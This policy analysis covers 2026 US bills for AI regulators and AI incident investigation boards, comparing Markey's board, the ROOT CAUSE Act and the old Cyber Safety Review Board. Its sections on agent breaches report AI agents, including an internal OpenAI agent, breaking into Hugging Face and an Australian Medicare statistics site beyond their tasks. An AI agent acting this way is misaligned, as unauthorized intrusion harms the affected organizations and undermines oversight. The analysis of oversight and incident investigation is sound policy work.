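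Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to others. It would also let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow.

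Under any of the three, the regulator would need skilled testers, and the center is the obvious place in Commerce to find them. Merging the center with the regulator would end the center's dependence on companies' goodwill, but companies would then be showing their models to people who can punish them. Lawmakers could instead keep the two separate, as Congress did when it separated accident investigation from the regulation of air travel, but they would then have to decide how much the center should tell the regulator.

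A regulator would also take time to build. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, so the government would still depend on voluntary testing for at least that long.

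## The 2026 bills for an AI incident investigation board

The Commerce Department's center tests AI models before companies release them, but no federal body is responsible for investigating after a model causes harm. In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into systems belonging to other organizations. In November, several important computer networks failed within a week, apparently by accident. Members of Congress introduced two bills that would each create a board to investigate AI incidents.

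### The AI agent breaches

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what it called an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Its security team and its own agents detected and stopped the activity, CFO Dive reported, and the two companies then investigated together. Anthropic soon reported that some of its models had caused breaches too. By December, models from Google and Meta had also carried out such hacks, according to Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

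Hugging Face noticed its intruder. The Australian government did not notice the agent that broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The site publishes statistics on health spending. In November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct what happened:

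- **June 19:** An internal OpenAI agent, working on a task about medical spending and without the usual safeguards of a public model, breaches the site and retrieves some non-public data.
- **By August 12:** OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
- **September 10:** OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public.
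- **September 11:** The agency's security team finds the email in its daily check of the inbox.
- **September 15:** The team confirms that the site had the weakness OpenAI described.
- **About September 19:** The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- **September 24:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public.

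OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Services Australia then added some further delay.

The harm was small. The government said nobody's personal information was exposed, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive". Albanese complained about the notice, which he said came "way too long" after the event and in an unacceptable form, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on September 22.

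Several Australian bodies are looking into the Medicare breach. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, was still investigating in late September, and three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach. But the best evidence about why the agent behaved as it did is in OpenAI's records in the United States.

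Congressional committees could subpoena those records, but no American agency is permanently responsible for obtaining them and explaining an incident to the public. AI companies let outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research examine some of their work, but the companies set the scope, terms and timing, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). In September OpenAI announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorization. The framework may well help, but OpenAI can change it at any time.

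### The November outages

On Thursday, November 12, Microsoft's email service began to fail around the world, and the failures continued into the next day. In a preliminary report, Microsoft blamed a surge in traffic, the loss of nearly 14 percent of its capacity for an unrelated reason, and a defect it had introduced in July while fixing something else. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the affected servers stopped responding.

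On Friday afternoon, instability spread across 17 of the 22 centers that direct high-altitude air traffic in the United States, and the government halted departures nationwide. Airlines and other operators then canceled about 12,500 flights, though the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says the failure did not directly cause all of these. Its early findings point to two sites that flooded the system with data. At one of them, in Arkansas, the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router.

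Within the same six days, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking at several large banks, and the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) went down. The NSA cited routine maintenance.

Officials did not attribute any of these failures to an attack. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said investigators had found no sign of malicious activity behind the halt in air traffic (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*). He argued that the cause of an outage matters less than whether systems can withstand it, because people mostly care that the water runs and the shops have food.

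That is a sensible priority for someone defending networks, but the right fix often depends on the cause. Microsoft's tests missed the defect partly because they concentrated on weaker hardware. Other cloud companies can check for the same mistake only because Microsoft explained it.

Microsoft's report also shows that a company can investigate itself usefully. In 2023, however, Microsoft left a false explanation of a hack uncorrected for months while the Cyber Safety Review Board pressed the company. The FAA is investigating its own failure alongside L3Harris, whose router work is part of the inquiry.

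Hanson reported that nobody in government has published an account of the four failures together. Senator Mark Warner suspects a common cause, a rush to patch software flaws that AI now finds faster than organizations can safely fix them. The explanations so far support this only in part, because Microsoft's defect dates from July and the NSA described ordinary maintenance. An incident review body could test Warner's idea by asking each organization what it had changed, when, and under what pressure. The old Board might not have done so, since it never reviewed an accidental outage, though its charter would have allowed it to.

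### Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an independent board in September 2026, as news of the Australian breach spread. He said the public was learning about the AI hacks "piecemeal" and could not rely on companies that had little incentive to disclose their failures.

The president would appoint the board's five members, subject to Senate confirmation. They would serve five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The board would have its own engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts, and would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce. In most of these respects, it resembles the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) far more than the Cyber Safety Review Board.

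Markey's board could subpoena witnesses. It would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, along with widespread weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal regulation.

These limits might exclude the incidents that prompted the bill. Services Australia is not part of the U.S. government, and Hugging Face would qualify only if the board treated it as critical infrastructure or as part of the supply chain. An American board could get OpenAI's records more easily than any Australian inquiry, so it would be a pity if the law kept it from investigating harm that American companies cause abroad. The November outages would probably also fall outside its main job, since no AI agent is known to have caused them.

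The board would also study near misses, in which someone "narrowly averted" an unauthorized hack. Near misses are more common than disasters and reveal many of the same weaknesses. But they leave no victim to complain, and often only the company knows that one happened, and the board could not subpoena records of an event it did not know about.

The board would work separately from regulators and would not assign "legal fault or liability". It could still criticize a company, as the Cyber Safety Review Board criticized Microsoft. The no-fault rule alone also would not stop a plaintiff's lawyer from quoting the board's report in court. A 2023 DHS draft would have barred the use of the Cyber Safety Review Board's reports in suits for damages, and a similar rule here would make the no-fault promise more reassuring to companies.

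### The ROOT CAUSE Act

On November 17, 2026, days after the air traffic failure, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to "determine root causes and develop recommendations to prevent similar incidents", according to the bill's official title. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for federal AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers.

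Robert Silvers, who chaired the old Board, supports the bill and says it would "mandate these reviews by law". DHS never had the old Board review SolarWinds, even though a presidential order required it, so a legal mandate would matter. Its effect would depend on who decides whether an incident is serious enough to require a review.

The bill aims to cover more than hacks, so it seems a better fit than Markey's for failures like those of November. Its main weakness is the board's location. Jeff Greene worried that the old Board would make hacking victims unwilling to confide in CISA if what they said might reach investigators. The same concern would apply here unless the law kept the new board's files separate from CISA's. The board would also sit inside an agency whose warnings and advice it might need to criticize.

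An existing agency could be a suitable place for the board. CISA already has technical staff, relationships with companies and some experience supporting a similar panel. Congress could also probably pass a bill for a new unit in an existing agency more easily than one for a new independent agency.

The table compares Markey's bill with the old Board and with the 2023 draft that CISA published. It leaves out the ROOT CAUSE Act because Hanson's report covers that bill's sponsors, purpose and place in CISA but not who would serve on its board, what they could demand or how much money they would have.

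| | Cyber Safety Review Board | 2023 DHS draft | Markey's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order and charter | Statute, inside DHS | Statute, independent |
| Who appoints members | CISA director | Secretary of Homeland Security | President, with Senate confirmation |
| Protection from dismissal | None | Two-year terms for outside members, with no limit on removal | Five-year terms; any limit on removal not reported |
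| Who opens a case | President, Secretary or CISA director | President, Secretary, or two-thirds of the Board | Not reported |
| Compulsion | None | Subpoenas, but not to government bodies | Subpoenas to witnesses |
| Money | No budget of its own | Permanent staff, but no sum authorized | Technical staff; sum not reported |
| Publication | "Whenever possible" | Required, but the Secretary could release only portions | Not reported |

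The provisions on funding and publication are the first to check in the two bills, because the Cyber Safety Review Board had to borrow its staff and the AI testing center stopped publishing its evaluations although nobody had abolished it.

### Would either board have survived January 2025?

The memo of January 20, 2025, which ended all memberships on DHS advisory committees, is a useful test.

The memo would not have applied to Markey's board, because the board would not be part of DHS or an advisory committee. But its members might still have lost their seats that month. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs, has nearly the same design. Congress created it by statute, it has five Senate-confirmed members with six-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. Within days of taking office, the Trump administration removed its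 three Democrats, leaving one member, too few to conduct official business.

A law that limits the grounds for dismissal may not help either. The NTSB's statute lets a president remove members for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump fired its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The NTSB kept working because it still had enough members and hundreds of staff.

Markey's board would also be harder to refill than the Cyber Safety Review Board. The CISA director could have appointed a new review board quickly, but five new members of Markey's board would each need a nomination and a Senate vote. CISA itself has gone almost two years without a confirmed director. The cap on one party's seats would keep a president from filling the board with allies, but it would not require the president to nominate anyone from the other party.

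Markey's design would have helped most with the Salt Typhoon review, which ended when the Board's members left. Permanent investigators would have stayed, kept the evidence and remembered the interviews, but they might not have been able to issue a final report without enough members to approve it. Congress could deal with this by letting members stay until their successors arrive and letting staff publish factual findings while seats are empty.

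The ROOT CAUSE Act's board could lose its members in different ways, depending on who they were. If they were part-time outside experts whom DHS appointed, a memo like the one from 2025 could remove all of them in a day. That memo emptied CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee even though a statute established the committee. If the members were full-time CISA employees, such a memo would not apply to them, but staff cuts like those that shrank CISA by a third might. In either case, a Secretary could not abolish the board itself without Congress.

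Both bills would protect a board's legal existence better than the 2021 order did, but neither could guarantee that the board would have members. Markey's bill would do more to preserve the investigators and their work.

### Objections and replies

Conflicts of interest were the main Republican complaint about the old Board, and they would be worse on an AI board. Relatively few people understand how the most advanced models behave, and many of them work for a handful of rival companies or own shares in them. A board might need such people to understand what it was investigating, but they could end up judging their competitors. Markey's bill would have the board hire its own technical staff, so the members would not have to supply all the expertise. The NTSB's practice of letting companies contribute experts under its supervision, without a vote, would also suit AI investigations.

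Companies also worry about confidentiality. An inquiry into an AI agent's behavior could involve unreleased models, training methods and unpatched software flaws. A board would need secure storage, strict disclosure rules and a way to publish findings without helping attackers. The old Board managed this reasonably well in its three reviews. The new bills could copy the legal protections that the 2023 draft offered to companies that volunteered information.

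Criminal law may be a bigger obstacle to candor. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires specific intent to gain unauthorized access, and in many of the reported cases no human asked the agent to break in. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested making AI developers criminally liable for such hacks. That might make companies more careful, but engineers who feared prosecution would have good reason to say as little as possible to investigators. Lawmakers who want both care and candor should decide in advance how far prosecutors may use what an investigation board learns.

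Another objection is that Washington already has enough review bodies. Senator Maggie Hassan counted at least 14 that did similar reviews in 2024. Warner's bill would add an AI Risk Board, which the Commerce Secretary would have to set up within 90 days, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill from September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for securing AI agents. Neither bill would set up investigations of particular failures, so they overlap less with an investigation board than their names suggest. Markey's board and the ROOT CAUSE board overlap much more with each other, and Congress has no obvious need for both.

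Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy nonprofit, told a House hearing on December 2, 2026 that the government should "put our existing laws to work", for example through the Federal Trade Commission. He traced the AI hacks to decisions by the people who designed the test environments, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs. He is probably right about the cause, but that is also a good argument for an investigation board, because somebody has to establish what those people decided and why. An enforcement case usually determines whether one company broke the law, but not how the rest of the industry can avoid the same mistake.

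At the same hearing, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, brought up the burden of regulation. He doubted the value of rules that take two or three years to write when the technology will have changed by then. This is less of a problem for an investigation board than for a regulator, because a board studies past events and does not write binding rules. A board still has to work quickly, though. The Microsoft review took about seven months, and by then an AI company may have replaced the model that caused the incident.

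A small company that has just been hacked may have to deal with the police, its insurer, its customers and several regulators. Another investigation would add to its work at a bad moment. The board could reduce this burden by waiting until the intruder is gone, as Greene recommended for the old Board, and by taking few cases. For an AI breach, it could start with the company whose agent did the damage. In the Australian case, OpenAI had the records and, by September, no emergency to manage.

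### How a board would learn about incidents

Markey's board and the ROOT CAUSE board would both depend on someone reporting the incident. Subpoenas would not have shortened the 83 days before Services Australia heard from OpenAI, because nobody outside OpenAI knew about the breach. A legal duty to report might have cut at least the 29 days that passed after OpenAI recorded the breach.

Other bills would require companies to report incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have top AI companies report them to the government, and would let DHS order those companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous. Legislation announced after the Hugging Face breach would also make developers preserve the records that investigators need, according to CFO Dive. Such a rule would have helped the Cyber Safety Review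 Board, since missing records limited its work on both Log4j and Microsoft. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, told the December hearing that Congress should make companies report serious incidents. After Anthropic's disclosure in July, Representative Lori Trahan said, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system" (CFO Dive).

A less strict proposal would keep reporting voluntary. Representatives Deborah Ross (D-NC), Jeff Hurd (R-CO), and Don Beyer (D-VA) introduced the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act in 2026. The bill would have NIST support a program for developers and others to report flaws in AI systems, according to *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from Ross's office. NIST already runs a national database of ordinary software flaws.

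The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), offered to the committee in June, defines an AI flaw broadly, as a set of conditions or behaviors that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone intended or suffered harm. An agent that tended to ignore limits on what it could access would probably count even if it had never broken into anything. NIST would work with industry, universities and others to agree on definitions and on how to rank flaws by severity, and would set up a national database or adapt an existing one.

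The bill is more cautious about incidents. It would have NIST convene experts to consider whether voluntary incident tracking would be useful and worth the cost, and NIST would report to Congress within three years. The bill authorizes no money, and NIST is already struggling to keep up with its catalog of ordinary software flaws.

A database of flaws would complement an investigation board, much as Jim Langevin's proposed Bureau of Cyber Statistics might have complemented the Cyber Safety Review Board. Aviation has both. Pilots send confidential reports of close calls to a NASA program, and the NTSB investigates accidents. But aviation also requires accidents to be reported, and a voluntary AI database would probably miss the incidents that companies found most embarrassing.

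### What happens to the bills in January

Both board bills were in committee in late November 2026 and will expire unless they pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The ROOT CAUSE Act had only 47 days from its introduction to the end of the session. Its supporters could try to attach it to the annual defense bill or a spending bill, but both attract many other proposals. The 2018 law that created CISA took three years to pass despite almost no opposition.

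Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and Hassan and Bennie Thompson are in line to chair the two homeland security committees. Both want to reverse the cuts at CISA, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). Thompson's stated priorities are to help the agency rehire, fund state and local defenders, and support the secure development of AI. Rebuilding CISA could help the ROOT CAUSE Act, because a new board inside the agency would need its staff, but rebuilding could also take priority over the bill.

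House Democrats promised at the December hearing that they would investigate AI companies themselves. Congressional committees already have subpoena power and can start in January without a new law. They are less suited to the work than a permanent board, since party control of them changes with elections and their members have political reasons to find fault. But a good committee investigation could establish facts about the 2026 breaches before a new board had any staff. Leiserson (2026) testified at the same hearing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and urged Congress in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* to "shore up our institutions".

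The bills face several obstacles. Luttrell announced in 2025 that he would not run again, so the ROOT CAUSE Act will need a new Republican sponsor to remain bipartisan. Rand Paul will lose his chairmanship but can still slow bills in the Senate, as he has done before from the minority. Michael Garcia, a former government cyber official now at a lobbying firm, jokingly suggested that many more cyber bills could advance if Paul left the homeland security committee.

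President Trump could veto either bill, and Democrats alone would not have the votes to override him. Trump prefers to let AI companies regulate themselves, though he has considered setting up an AI safety board. If Markey's bill became law in 2027, Trump would choose the board's first five members and a Democratic Senate would decide whether to confirm them.
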